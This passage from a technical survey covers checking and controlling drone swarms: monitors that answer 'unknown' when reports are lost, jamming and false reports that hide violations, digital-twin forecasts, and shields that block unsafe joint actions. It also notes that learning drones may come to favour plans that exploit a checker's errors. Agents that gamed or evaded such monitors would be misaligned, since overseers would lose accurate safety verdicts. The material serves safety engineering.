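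The main test used the attack described earlier, in which hostile text leads four simulated vehicles to divide a forbidden task. The vehicles committed three joint violations: they assembled the forbidden profile, exceeded the swarm's radio budget and entered a sensitive zone without permission. Kekatos and colleagues compared the local monitors, an ordinary central monitor and their evidence-aware central monitor, first without faults, then with one crucial report lost, then with one vehicle jammed.

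| Checker | No fault | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitors only | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 9 |
| Ordinary central monitor | 3 of 3 found | 2 of 3 found | 1 of 3 found | 3 |
| Evidence-aware monitor | 3 of 3 found | 2 of 3 found, 1 unknown | 1 of 3 found, 2 unknown | 0 |

The evidence-aware monitor found no more violations than the ordinary one, but it withheld the all-clear when it missed one. Counting nine false all-clears against the local monitors is a little unfair, because they were not designed to test joint rules. The researchers counted an all-clear for the whole mission whenever every local monitor reported compliance.

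A system needs both the check for gaps in the numbering and the clock, because each prevented false all-clears that the other missed. Removing only the gap check led to one false all-clear, caused by the lost report, and removing only the clock led to two, both caused by the jamming.

Kekatos and colleagues also ran 500 missions with random vehicles, timing and harmless background activity. When they dropped a random crucial report, the ordinary monitor gave a false all-clear every time and the evidence-aware one never did. This follows from the design, since only the evidence-aware monitor checks for gaps. The result doesn't depend on one particular scenario, but it doesn't estimate how often either monitor would fail in the field.

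The researchers' preferred score is the share of violations that a checker does not silently clear. Their evidence-aware monitor scored 100 per cent and the ordinary monitor scored 50. But a checker that always answered "unknown" would also score 100 per cent, so the score means little without the number of definite answers. When the researchers replayed a legitimate mission with the same faults, the evidence-aware monitor sometimes answered "unknown" but raised no false alarms.

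Lost reports can also mislead a checker that relies on summaries of them. In another test, one squad collected three pieces of the profile and a second squad collected the fourth. When one of the first squad's three reports went missing, its coordinator marked the squad's summary as incomplete, and the mission monitor returned "unknown". A mission monitor that ignored this mark cleared the mission.

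Computing the verdict takes very little time, even for a large swarm. The mission monitor needed 1.2 milliseconds to evaluate a simulated swarm of 1,000 vehicles. Deciding that a silent vehicle is in trouble takes far longer. The researchers tested three time limits in 300 missions with irregular communications:

| Silence allowed | False silence flags per mission | Time to detect jamming |
|---|---|---|
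| 2 seconds | about 2.9 | not given |
| 5 seconds | about 0.5 | about 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0 | about 9 seconds |

They judged five seconds the best compromise. In the four seconds it takes to detect the jamming, the gap between two drones closing at 20 m/s shrinks by 80 metres. This kind of check therefore suits slow violations, such as assembling a profile, and cannot replace collision avoidance.

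Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They built the simulated mission to isolate each mechanism, with the correct answers known in advance. The main results assume that vehicles may stop reporting but do not send false reports, and the paper has no full proof that the method of combining verdicts is sound.

### Why no checker can always answer

In a follow-up, Kekatos and colleagues supplied much of the missing theory and proved that a checker sometimes has to answer "unknown". Suppose it must give a verdict at a fixed time and has received reports of three of the four forbidden pieces. The last vehicle may have collected the fourth piece and had its report jammed by an attacker, or it may have collected nothing. The checker receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. "Not violated" would be wrong in the first case, and "violated"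 would be wrong in the second.

When an attacker can suppress reports, no checker can always give a correct, definite verdict by its deadline. Better software doesn't help, because the checker lacks the information it needs. The proof no longer applies if one vehicle holds all the evidence, if the checker can wait as long as it likes, or if every message arrives within a known time, since the checker can then draw a conclusion from a missing report. Good radios can nearly meet the last condition in ordinary conditions, but not against a jammer.

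*On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance between alarms and all-clears. For many rules, part of the record can prove a violation, but only the whole record can prove compliance, because an unseen event might break the rule. For example, two reports can prove that two drones came too close, but the checker needs every drone's position at all times to show that no two ever did.

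Rules about the order of events are even harder to check. Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025), in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, studied teams of monitors that may crash and may take any length of time over each step. They proved that such a team cannot decide any property that depends on the real-time order of events, however many verdicts it may choose from, so adding "probably" or "almost certainly" to "unknown" would not help. Earlier researchers had found that a limited number of verdicts is enough for any property, but they excluded properties that depend on real-time order and assumed that the monitored system does not change while the monitors communicate, which is not true of flying drones.

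Time stamps help to get around this, and the swarm of Kekatos and colleagues relies on them to check that permission comes before entry. In their original tests, with a five-second window for the permission, setting the vehicles' clocks wrong by ten seconds or more turned the verdict into "unknown". The clock errors didn't affect the count of drones in a zone, because the count doesn't depend on which drone entered first.

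### Putting a date on the all-clear

The checker can still rule out violations up to a past moment. In the follow-up by Kekatos and colleagues, each vehicle regularly sends a short summary with the time and the number of its latest report. Once the checker has every report up to that number, it has the vehicle's complete record up to that time. Its verdict then covers the period up to the latest moment for which every vehicle's record is complete. If three vehicles' records are complete up to 14:03:20 and the fourth's only up to 14:03:12, the verdict is "not violated up to 14:03:12".

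*Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) uses a similar cut-off and points out that inaccurate clocks make it less certain which events fall before it. Jamming one vehicle stops the date from advancing. The old verdict remains correct but becomes steadily less useful, and a commander who overlooks the date could mistake it for a current all-clear.

The checker should raise an alarm as soon as the reports prove a violation, even before the cut-off, and wait for complete records only before giving an all-clear. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) warns that a monitor which holds messages back until it can put them in order may delay an alarm that the messages received so far already justify.

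In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, leaving out the summaries saved 24 of the 364 bytes that each vehicle sent per period, less than 7 per cent, but caused 25 false all-clears in 72 checks. One cause was the loss of a vehicle's last report, which left no later report to expose the gap. Keeping the summaries but sending only half the reports produced no false all-clears, but all 69 verdicts were "unknown". Even with all reports and summaries, 26 of 69 verdicts were "unknown", though two of the three test runs contained a fault.

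To check coverage rules, the checker also needs evidence of whether a drone that stops reporting has left its sector. The drone may have gone home and left the sector unwatched, or it may still be watching while an attacker jams its reports. When the checker assumed that silent drones had left, it stopped expecting reports from their sectors and gave 24 false all-clears. When it assumed that they were still there, it left the verdict open in 27 checks where the drone's departure had already determined it. Both problems disappeared once drones sent a numbered message before leaving. A drone that crashes can't send one, so the checker must still return "unknown" in that case.

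The follow-up also found that the original system could lose reports without detecting the loss. A squad coordinator may be a vehicle, and if an enemy destroys it, any reports it hasn't passed on are lost too. Because the coordinator had numbered the reports, its successor restarted the numbering and the gap went undetected. The checker gave false all-clears in all six test runs, and these continued for the rest of the mission if the reports were permanently lost. When the vehicles numbered their own reports, the false all-clears lasted only until the next report from an affected vehicle. Dating the verdicts eliminated them. To recover the lost reports, the vehicles also had to keep copies until the mission monitor, not just the coordinator, had confirmed receipt.

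### Why a false report needs an independent witness

All these mechanisms detect missing reports, but a false report can arrive on time with the right sequence number and a valid signature. If a drone reports sending 200 bytes, the checker receives the same message whether the drone sent 200 or 300. The checker needs evidence from outside the drone to tell which amount it sent.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this in a small extension of their original experiment. The vehicles together reported 800 bytes of radio traffic, within their limit of 900, but had sent 1,200. A checker that used only their own reports passed the mission. A separate radio receiver measured the true total, and the checker used its data to find the breach and identify the vehicles that had under-reported. When the researchers jammed the receiver, the verdict became "unknown".

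The checker can rely on a single observer's report only if it trusts that observer. If any observer might send false reports, the checker has to count how many observers agree. Rodríguez and colleagues worked out how many observers each event needs when up to t of them may be faulty. If faulty observers only stop working, t + 1 are enough, since at least one will still report. If they can send false reports, each event needs 2t + 1.

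If one observer may be lying, for example, two observers are too few. The checker gets one report whether the liar hides a real event or invents a false one, so it can't tell the two cases apart. With three observers, at least two honest ones report a real event, while an event invented by a single liar gets only one report. These thresholds apply even when no message is lost, so a real radio network may need more observers.

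The number of observers needed soon becomes impractical for a swarm. If three of ten drones might be compromised, seven would have to observe every event, which would remove most of the benefit of spreading out. In the forbidden task, only one vehicle collected each piece, so the checker had no second observer. Designers can reduce the burden by checking only the most important claims, or by using instruments that are harder to compromise, such as a receiver on the ground. The observers must also be able to fail independently, because two drones misled by the same false GPS signal would agree and both be wrong.

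### When "unknown" stops the mission

The swarm needs a rule for what the drones do when the verdict is "unknown". If they always stop, an attacker can halt the swarm by jamming it, without having to deceive the checker. In Kekatos and colleagues' main test, jamming one of four vehicles made two of the three verdicts "unknown". Even without an attacker, their five-second limit on silence would stop a swarm needlessly about once every two missions. Larger swarms would probably stop more often because they have more radio links that can stall.

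Ignoring an "unknown" result is no better. The evidence-aware monitor found exactly as many violations as the ordinary one, and reporting the others as "unknown" achieves nothing if the commander carries on regardless. The attacker can then hide a violation by jamming the report that would reveal it.

The best response depends on the rule and on how much harm a delay could do. If the checker can't tell whether the swarm has assembled a forbidden profile, the drones can delay transmitting their data and carry on with everything else. If it can't confirm that anyone is watching a sector, the commander can send another drone. Kekatos and colleagues similarly note that a commander who knows which sector can't be certified can hold or reassign the drones. Uncertainty about the distance between two drones is more urgent, and they may have to slow down or spread out before a human can assess the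 situation.

Designers can also prepare stricter local rules for when drones lose contact with the checker. If the drones share a radio budget by the method described earlier, lowering some limits before raising others, each drone can keep its last limit when contact fails and the total will stay within budget. Jamming then makes the swarm less flexible but doesn't stop the mission. To prevent a forbidden profile of the facility, designers could make permission to collect information about it expire unless the checker renews it. A jammer could then block that task but not the rest of the survey.

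This works for rules that a drone can obey by doing less, but not for coverage, where doing less may cause the violation. A jammer can keep the coverage verdict at "unknown" for as long as it cuts the drones off, even if they are all at their posts. In one test, a verdict of "unknown" changed to "violated" when a silent vehicle regained contact and its evidence arrived. Until contact returns, the commander has to decide whether to continue the patrol without confirmation or call it off.

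## How far a simulation can predict what the swarm will do

Even complete and truthful reports cover only what has already happened. To prevent a violation, the checker also needs a forecast, which it can make by running the drones' decision software in a simulation. But the simulation may differ from the real world in ways that make the forecast wrong.

### A predictive check, step by step

Suppose six drones are surveying a river, and no more than two may be over a certain bridge at once. They have agreed on a plan for the next minute, and the checker has to decide whether to let them fly it.

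The checker first copies the swarm's current state into a digital twin. Besides positions and speeds, the copy has to include each drone's map, task and battery level, and the memory of its decision software, because two drones in the same place may behave differently if these are not the same.

The twin then simulates the minute. Each simulated drone uses the same decision software as the real one, while a physics model calculates how the drone moves and a radio model determines which messages arrive. If the drones' separate decisions would lead them to crowd the bridge in real flight, the same crowding should appear in the simulation.

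A single run shows only one way the simulated minute could go. The checker therefore repeats the run many times with different winds, radio delays and faults. It also varies the starting positions, because the reported positions are accurate only to within a few metres. After each run, it checks whether the swarm broke the rule, as it would for a real flight, and counts the violations.

The checker approves the plan if few enough of the simulated runs break a rule. If 45 of 3,000 runs put three drones over the bridge, it can look for what those runs have in common, such as a message that arrived more than a second late. It could then delay one drone's departure by ten seconds and repeat the whole test. If no change helps, it refuses the plan.

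Forecasting is much harder than keeping the twin up to date. In *GO-Flock* (2025), six real drones and three virtual ones flew together through a simulated forest, while a twin copied the real drones' movements from data that arrived ten times a second. The real drones' speed was off by about 0.3 m/s, which amounts to three centimetres between updates. But if the error always pointed the same way and a ten-second forecast ignored it, the drone would end up three metres from its predicted position.

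### How many runs are enough

The share of runs that break the rule is an estimate of the probability that the plan will break it. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in statistics, limits how far wrong this estimate is likely to be. For n independent runs,

P(estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

whatever the true probability is. To get within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. That requires n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs.

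An estimate from about 18,000 runs is still too coarse for a strict safety limit, because the true probability could be almost 1 in 100 even when the estimate is zero. Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million.

The checker only has to establish that the probability of a violation is below the limit, not its exact value. If a plan breaks the rule with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, this falls to 5 per cent after about 3,000 runs. So 3,000 runs without a violation support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability is below 1 in 1,000. A test that allows one violation needs about 4,700 runs for the same limit. For a limit of 1 in a million, the checker needs about three million runs without a violation.

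A risk of 1 in 1,000 applies to each forecast, so the overall risk grows with the number of forecasts. If the checker approves a new plan every minute and each plan has exactly that risk, the chance of at least one violation in an hour is about 6 per cent.

Random runs are also inefficient for studying rare faults. If a motor fails once in 10,000 minutes of flight, six drones will have only about two failures in 3,000 simulated minutes. The checker can instead simulate a separate batch of runs, each with a motor failure. If a tenth of these break the rule, motor failures add about 6/10,000 × 1/10, or 6 in 100,000, to the plan's risk.

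These figures apply only to the simulated world. The simulation draws wind speeds from a range that engineers chose. If that range stops at 8 m/s, another million runs will provide no evidence about a gust of 12 m/s. More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a mistake in the physics model or add a fault that nobody thought to simulate.

### Checking every possibility

Random runs can also miss an unlikely sequence of events that the simulation allows. Model checking would find it, but the number of joint states grows very fast, as it did for the robots on an 8 × 8 grid. Ten drones on a map of 100 cells have up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint positions, even without speeds, headings or battery levels. A computer that examined a billion positions per second would need more than 3,000 years to examine them all.

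Some programs store large, regular sets of states in compact form instead of listing each state. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* reports that one such program checked 30 robots, with about 10²⁷ joint states, in 18 seconds. Checking 60 robots took over 14 minutes, and the program didn't finish checking 90 within an hour. But these robots were unusually easy to analyse, because each moved along its own track and could not get in another's way.

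Engineers can also simplify the model, which they call abstraction. If the drones are identical, the model can record only how many are in each cell, not which ones. For ten drones on 100 cells, this reduces the number of joint positions from 10²⁰ to about 4 × 10¹³, which the same computer could examine in half a day.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, left out the map. They modelled robots that search for food, grab it, carry it to a nest, return without any, or rest. A hundred robots, each doing one of these five things, have about 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint states. Counting only how many robots are doing each thing reduces this to about 4.6 million, before timers and energy are added. This let them check swarms of several hundred robots. For swarms of 100 to 200, they calculated a probability of 0.99 that at least ten robots would always be searching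 after the first 2,000 seconds.

A model without positions can't show whether two drones come too close. Konur and colleagues also left out the robots' efforts to avoid each other. Their model moves the expected number of robots, rounded to a whole number, from one group to another, so it omits chance variation. Suppose ten drones each have an independent 10 per cent chance of entering a zone meant for two. On average one enters, so a model of averages would show no problem, but three or more will enter about 7 per cent of the time. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* argues more generally that such an analysis is only as good as its statistical approximation and assumptions.

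### Results for swarms of any size

Some systems have a cutoff, a small swarm size at which engineers can check a rule instead of checking it on larger swarms. For the class of systems in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, a rule that mentions two robots holds for every larger swarm if it holds for a swarm of two. The paper's program checked the two-robot case in under a tenth of a second.

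The proof works because extra robots can copy what one of the two robots in the rule does, and they never change how the others move, except at steps that all the robots take together. Drones that swerve to avoid each other don't fit this description. In the radio experiment by Dixon and colleagues, two robots moving in step always regained contact, but a third could be left behind for good.

The model in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) allows more interaction. Its robots can respond to how many neighbours are in range, act at different times and drop out during the mission, but they still have to be identical and fairly simple. The method tracks the robots mentioned in the rule individually and merges all the others into one abstract robot. To check that no more than two drones enter a zone, for example, it would track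 three, because the rule fails exactly when some three are inside together.

For the merged robots, the model records which states are occupied but not how many robots are in each. When one of them leaves a cell, the model has to allow for both an empty cell and one that still holds another robot. This covers everything a real swarm could do, plus some things it couldn't. If the rule holds in the abstract model, it holds for every swarm with more robots than the method tracks individually. But if the rule fails, the failure may be one that no real swarm could produce, so the right verdict is "unknown".

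The abstract model can also be large. A grid of 100 cells has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns of occupied and empty cells, more than the 10²⁰ joint positions of ten drones. But the number of patterns stays the same for a thousand drones. Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrate their method on a two-by-two grid, using the radio rules for keeping robots together that Winfield and colleagues studied.

Grid models can also miss collisions. If a model only forbids two drones from being in the same cell, drones in neighbouring cells can swap places in one step, although real drones would collide halfway. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* therefore argues for models that include continuous motion as well as discrete steps, which makes exhaustive checking even harder.

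Engineers can compromise by making random runs through a formal model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, by Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, applies both this statistical method and exhaustive checking to a swarm of flying vehicles that search for a target the way ants search for food. The sample sizes above apply to the random runs. Exhaustive checks seem best suited to finding flaws in the drones' rules before a mission, when there is time to wait and a simple model may be enough to expose them. During flight, the checker needs a forecast based on the swarm's actual position and the actual wind.

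### When to trust a digital twin

A checker should recognise when a forecast is unreliable and return "unknown". Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in simulated networks of 8 to 64 agents. Their digital twin was a neural network that predicted every agent's next state, then used that prediction to predict the following state, and so on. They counted a forecast as a failure if it differed from the simulator by more than a set amount at any step.

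They tested three warning signs. The first two are the twin's recent errors and the disagreement between several separately trained twins. These can look the same in a network that damps errors and one that spreads them, so Nguyen and Nguyen added an estimate of how errors grow:

eₖ = Jₖeₖ₋₁ + d

Here eₖ is the error after step k, and d is the new error each step adds. The matrix Jₖ describes how a small change in any agent's state affects the prediction for all agents at the next step. Multiplying these matrices shows how much an error in one agent's position, for instance, could distort the forecast for the rest.

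Over ten steps, a small error shrank to about 40 per cent of its size in a network whose agents moved towards agreement, going by the measured average rate. It stayed about the same in a network of oscillators and grew about sixfold in a chaotic network. If drones behaved like the chaotic network, an initial position error of half a metre would grow to about three metres in ten steps.

Nguyen and Nguyen scored their warning system by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged forecasts that fail, and recall is the share of failing forecasts that the system flags. A perfect system scores 1. On oscillator networks larger than those used in training, adding the information about error growth raised the score by 0.13 over a comparable system without it. The gain was 0.09 when the pattern of connections was also new. The score fell slightly in the networks that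 moved towards agreement, so the method missed the researchers' target of an improvement in every case.

The gain was greatest when the oscillators influenced each other moderately, and it disappeared when they didn't interact. For a swarm, the extra warning sign would probably be most useful when drones are close enough to keep reacting to each other, for example at a narrow gap. The information seems to matter more than the particular design. When Nguyen and Nguyen gave the comparison system the same information, the difference shrank from about 0.09 to 0.04 and was no longer statistically clear.

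They also used the twin to choose changes to the network, such as removing a connection. In the oscillators, simulating each option with several twins and picking the one with the best predicted outcome achieved about 99 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice. Picking the option the twin could predict most accurately worked much less well, and with a simplified twin it did worse than a random choice. A checker that preferred predictable plans could make the same mistake, because a plan that ends in a collision may be very easy to predict.

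A twin can correctly rank plan A as safer than plan B even when both break the rule, so good rankings may not be enough for approving plans. To approve a plan, the checker needs a reliable probability that it will break the rule, and Nguyen and Nguyen leave open whether their risk estimates stay accurate when agents influence each other more strongly than in training. Their systems were also abstract networks, with no aircraft, wind or radio. The "real" system was another computer simulation, so they did not test how well a simulation predicts actual flight.

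### What happens when simulated swarms fly

Several groups have tuned swarms in simulation and then flown them. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes an early large-scale demonstration. The flocking method had 11 adjustable settings, including how strongly drones repel each other. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps varying the best settings found so far, tuned them using 15,000 tests for each speed. Each test simulated a ten-minute flight of 100 drones, with a one-second radio delay and noisy sensors.

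The best test at 4 m/s scored 0.92 out of 1 and had no collisions. In another 100 simulations of the chosen settings, the average score was only 0.81 and there were occasional collisions. The best score from 15,000 noisy tests is usually partly due to luck, so a checker that tries many plans and keeps the best needs to test that plan again with fresh runs.

Before flying, Vásárhelyi and colleagues increased the repulsion between the drones and made other settings more cautious. Thirty drones then flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, at up to 8 m/s, without colliding. Because of these changes, the flights are better evidence for leaving extra room between drones than for the simulation's accuracy. Small errors in a simulation's assumptions can greatly change its predictions. At a simulated 32 m/s, the flock averaged 3.5 collisions per run with a one-second radio delay and, if the radio range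 was long enough, none with a shorter delay.

Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, made a more direct comparison with 100 drones that crossed the same airspace to separate destinations. With matching settings, the drones' average speed towards their destinations was 3.52 m/s in simulation and 3.57 m/s in the real flight. Some drones came closer together than the three-metre safety distance, but none collided or came closer than 1.5 metres. Averages are fairly easy to predict because individual errors tend to cancel out, but safety depends on the smallest distance between any two drones at any point in the flight. The researchers advise anyone repeating the flight to allow for a larger difference between simulation and reality and to make the drones avoid each other from further away.

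A forecast for a small swarm may not apply to a large one. In constant-density simulations by Balázs and colleagues, a swarm of 5,000 drones had about 270 times as many dangerously close approaches as a swarm of 100, although it was only 50 times as large.

Newer work often uses learned policies, which are control software developed through trial and error in simulation. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared two such policies for racing drones. Neither failed or collided in simulation, but in real flight the policy trained by competing against another drone failed and collided substantially less often than the other.

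Some policies trained in simulation transfer well to real drones. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two small drones used such a policy to carry a load together. The typical error in holding position was 6.4 centimetres in still air and 7.7 in a wind of 3.5 m/s. But the task was easier than it would be outdoors, because a motion-capture system gave each drone the positions of the load and the other drone.

Testing in a second simulator can reveal some of the gap between simulation and reality before a real flight. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes a single-drone policy trained in one simulator and tested in a more detailed one. Across 100 flights, the average deepest incursion into an obstacle grew from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests making obstacles larger during training to compensate. The policy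 then flew about a tenth of the test cases on a real drone without any incursions. That is encouraging, but by the formula used earlier, ten flights without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) proposes using formal models, simple and detailed simulations, and real robots to corroborate one another. A checker can likewise test its forecasts by comparing each one with the flight that followed. Suppose the twin has overestimated the smallest distance between drones by at most g metres in 59 comparable flights. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the overestimate will stay within g on at least 95 per cent of such flights, so the checker can add g to the required distance. The same confidence for 999 flights in 1,000 requires about 3,000 real flights. Simulation can't reduce that number unless someone has already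 established its accuracy.

### Software that changes after the check

A forecast assumes that the drones will fly with the software the checker simulated. *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) proposes drones that keep learning during the mission. Each drone would adjust its controller every 10 to 50 milliseconds, and groups would learn to coordinate over periods of up to a second. A strategic level would choose new plans every few seconds and try out each one in a digital twin before the swarm used it.

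Bychkov calls the twin a pre-filter that is "not itself a formal safety guarantee". The safety argument depends on other parts of the design. Each drone's program evaluates emergency actions before mission actions, and learning can't alter certain responses, such as avoiding collisions and returning to base. These protections mostly concern one drone at a time, so they wouldn't stop a swarm from assembling a forbidden profile. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

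Its typical timings show why a twin may be able to screen strategies without establishing that they are safe. Five half-second rounds of adaptation in the twin take 2.5 seconds, and sending out the result takes another two. At the proposed top speed of 1,000 times real time, the five rounds cover at most 2,500 simulated seconds, or about 41 one-minute flights, which is enough to reject a plan that usually fails. Running 3,000 such flights in the same 2.5 seconds would require about 72 of these simulators in parallel.

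In those 4.5 seconds, each drone would also adjust its own controller between 90 and 450 times. Bychkov limits the size of each adjustment, but many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one. A simple bound shows how little change a strict safety claim can tolerate. Suppose N drones each make T decisions, and the new software chooses differently from the checked software with probability at most δ each time. Then

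risk with new software ≤ risk with checked software + NTδ

because the two flights can differ only if at least one decision differs. Ten drones that each decide once a second make 600 decisions in a minute. To add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the risk, the new software may choose differently at most once in 600,000 decisions. The bound assumes the worst, since most changed decisions would be harmless, but the checker can't know which ones are harmless without simulating them.

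Learning in flight also undermines methods that treat all drones as identical. Bychkov's drones would start with the same controller but become different as they gained different experience. This may make the swarm more adaptable, but a model that merges the drones into groups would no longer describe them.

The simplest solution is to stop the drones from learning during a mission and check each new version on the ground. The drones in *CrazyMARL* flew this way, each running the same compiled policy. If drones must learn in flight, they can send their latest settings to the twin, and the checker's approval can expire once those settings have changed too much. This doesn't work if communications fail. Bychkov's drones are designed to keep adapting even when completely cut off, and the checker could then only return "unknown".

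### Drones that react to the checker

The checker's decisions can also change the behaviour it was trying to predict. Suppose it forecasts that four drones will crowd over the bridge and rejects all four plans. Each drone then picks its next-best route, which is through the same narrow side channel. If the checker tests each new plan as if the other three drones will stay where they are, it may approve all four, and the drones will crowd into the channel instead.

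To avoid this, the checker has to simulate how all the drones would respond to a refusal. The twin therefore needs a model of the checker as well as the drones. An exact copy of the checker won't work, because it would have to run its own forecasts, each containing another copy, and so on without end. Designers could use a simplified version, or allow only one round of new plans before the drones must hover and wait.

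The racing experiments are the closest evidence on this problem, though they involved a competing drone, not a checker. Some opponents behaved in ways the policy had not met in training. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* concludes that when a policy depends on another agent's behaviour, its performance against new opponents is hard to predict. Similarly, drones that learned to fly without a checker may behave unexpectedly when one starts refusing their plans.

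Passing the test is also weaker evidence that a plan is safe if the drones keep proposing plans until one passes. A plan with a true risk of a violation of 1 in 1,000 per run has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without one. If the drones propose 20 such plans and the checker tests each with fresh random runs, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The checker can bring this back down to about 5 per cent with only about twice as many runs, or 6,000 per plan.

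More simulation runs don't help if the drones learn to exploit errors in the twin. Suppose the twin underestimates turbulence near buildings. If the checker refuses their open-air routes, the drones may learn that routes close to walls usually pass, and so fly more often where the forecast is too optimistic. This can happen without any intent, because learning favours whatever gets approved. Designers should therefore measure the twin's accuracy separately on approved plans, since it could be accurate for most proposed plans and still be wrong about many of those the drones fly.

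## Blocking unsafe combinations of actions

A forecast helps only if the checker can act on it safely and in time. Interventions are easiest to analyse when they concern discrete choices, such as whether a drone moves to the next cell, waits or enters a zone. The checker can then act as a shield, blocking unsafe choices before the drones carry them out. Continuous commands for speed and direction need other methods.

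### Building a shield

Engineers compute a shield before the flight, starting with a model that lists the swarm's possible states and where each joint action (one action per drone) can lead. The model can be rough. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) suggests that low-resolution satellite images could provide enough detail for a search-and-rescue team's shield, although the robots would still have to learn the real terrain.

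The engineers then mark the bad states, such as two drones in one cell, and treat the mission as a game between the swarm and its surroundings. In each round the swarm picks a joint action, and the surroundings can produce any outcome that the model permits. The swarm loses if it ever enters a bad state. The game doesn't use probabilities, so an unlikely gust counts as much as a likely one.

A program solves the game by working backwards. Let W₀ be all the states that are not bad. Then

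Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ from which some joint action has all its possible outcomes in Wₖ

The program repeats this step until it removes no more states. From any state that remains, the swarm can stay safe for ever. The shield allows a joint action only if all its outcomes are among the remaining states.

Suppose a drone flies along a row of cells towards a mast. It can move at most two cells per step, and each move can differ in length from the last by at most one cell. If it has just moved two cells and is now one cell from the mast, its next move must cover at least one cell, so it will hit the mast. The program therefore deletes this state. When the drone is three cells away after a two-cell move, the shield blocks another two-cell move, which would lead to the deleted state, and allows a one-cell move. A checker that tested only whether the next state was a crash would allow both moves.

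*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to use a shield. In pre-shielding, the drone receives a list of safe actions and picks one. In post-shielding, the drone proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe.

### Two drones and one empty cell

Two drones share a row of six cells, with drone A in cell 3 and drone B in cell 5. Each can move left, stay or move right. If A moves right and B moves left, they collide in cell 4. Each drone's local check still allows its move, because cell 4 is empty and the move would be safe if the other drone stayed where it was. The other eight of the nine joint actions are safe, so a central shield blocks only this one.

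The shield designed by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues intervenes only when a joint action is unsafe, and then changes as few agents' actions as possible. In their example, two agents are in neighbouring cells, and one stays while the other tries to move left into its cell. The shield changes (stay, left) to (stay, stay), which overrules only the agent that was trying to move. But if two drones are both about to enter an empty cell between them, stopping either one would prevent the collision, so the rule doesn't determine which to stop.

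Which drone the shield holds back can matter a good deal. If B is low on battery and its base is to the left, holding B back may mean the swarm loses it. If the shield always holds B back, B may never get through a busy crossing. Holding both back favours neither drone, but if their software is deterministic, they will make the same proposals at each following step.

The choice of which drone to overrule also affects what the drones learn. Most research on shields for several agents concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalises each agent whose action it changes. If it always overruled drone B, B would learn to give way and drone A would not, even though their proposed actions contributed equally to the danger.

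### Ten drones, 9.8 million joint actions

If each of ten drones can hover or move in one of four directions, the swarm has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions at every step. A program that builds a central shield may have to consider all of them for each joint state, and the number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of drones.

The shield has less to compute during flight. It looks up one proposed joint action and, if that action is unsafe, finds a close replacement. Only 10 × 4 = 40 alternatives change one drone's action, and 45 × 16 = 720 change two. But the shield needs the set of safe states to judge any of them, and that set takes a long time to compute.

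ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling tried to build one for a line of three cars, two of them controlled by agents. They stopped the program after 12 hours, when it had done less than 3 per cent of the work.

A central shield also has to wait for every drone's proposed action. Phillips and colleagues measured 40 per cent message loss outdoors. If messages were lost independently at that rate, the proposals from ten drones would all arrive at the first attempt in only 0.6 per cent of steps.

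### Smaller shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduced the calculation by dividing the map into blocks of cells, each with its own shield that covers only the agents inside it. An agent can cross a border only if one block's shield allows it to leave and the other's allows it to enter. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is, and the shields account for that possibility in advance.

These factored shields prevented every collision in tests with two agents on four maps, using blocks of 3 × 3 cells. But the border checks slowed the agents down, and on one map the average reward was 37.96, compared with 73.94 under a central shield. In another test, four shielded agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, they had about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in another.

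The main weakness of this early work is crowding. Brorholt and colleagues note that factored shields save little computation unless very few agents interact. If ten drones gather in one block, its shield must again check 9.8 million joint actions. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* proposes shields that merge and split as the situation changes. Brorholt and colleagues object that dynamic shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety for the whole mission.

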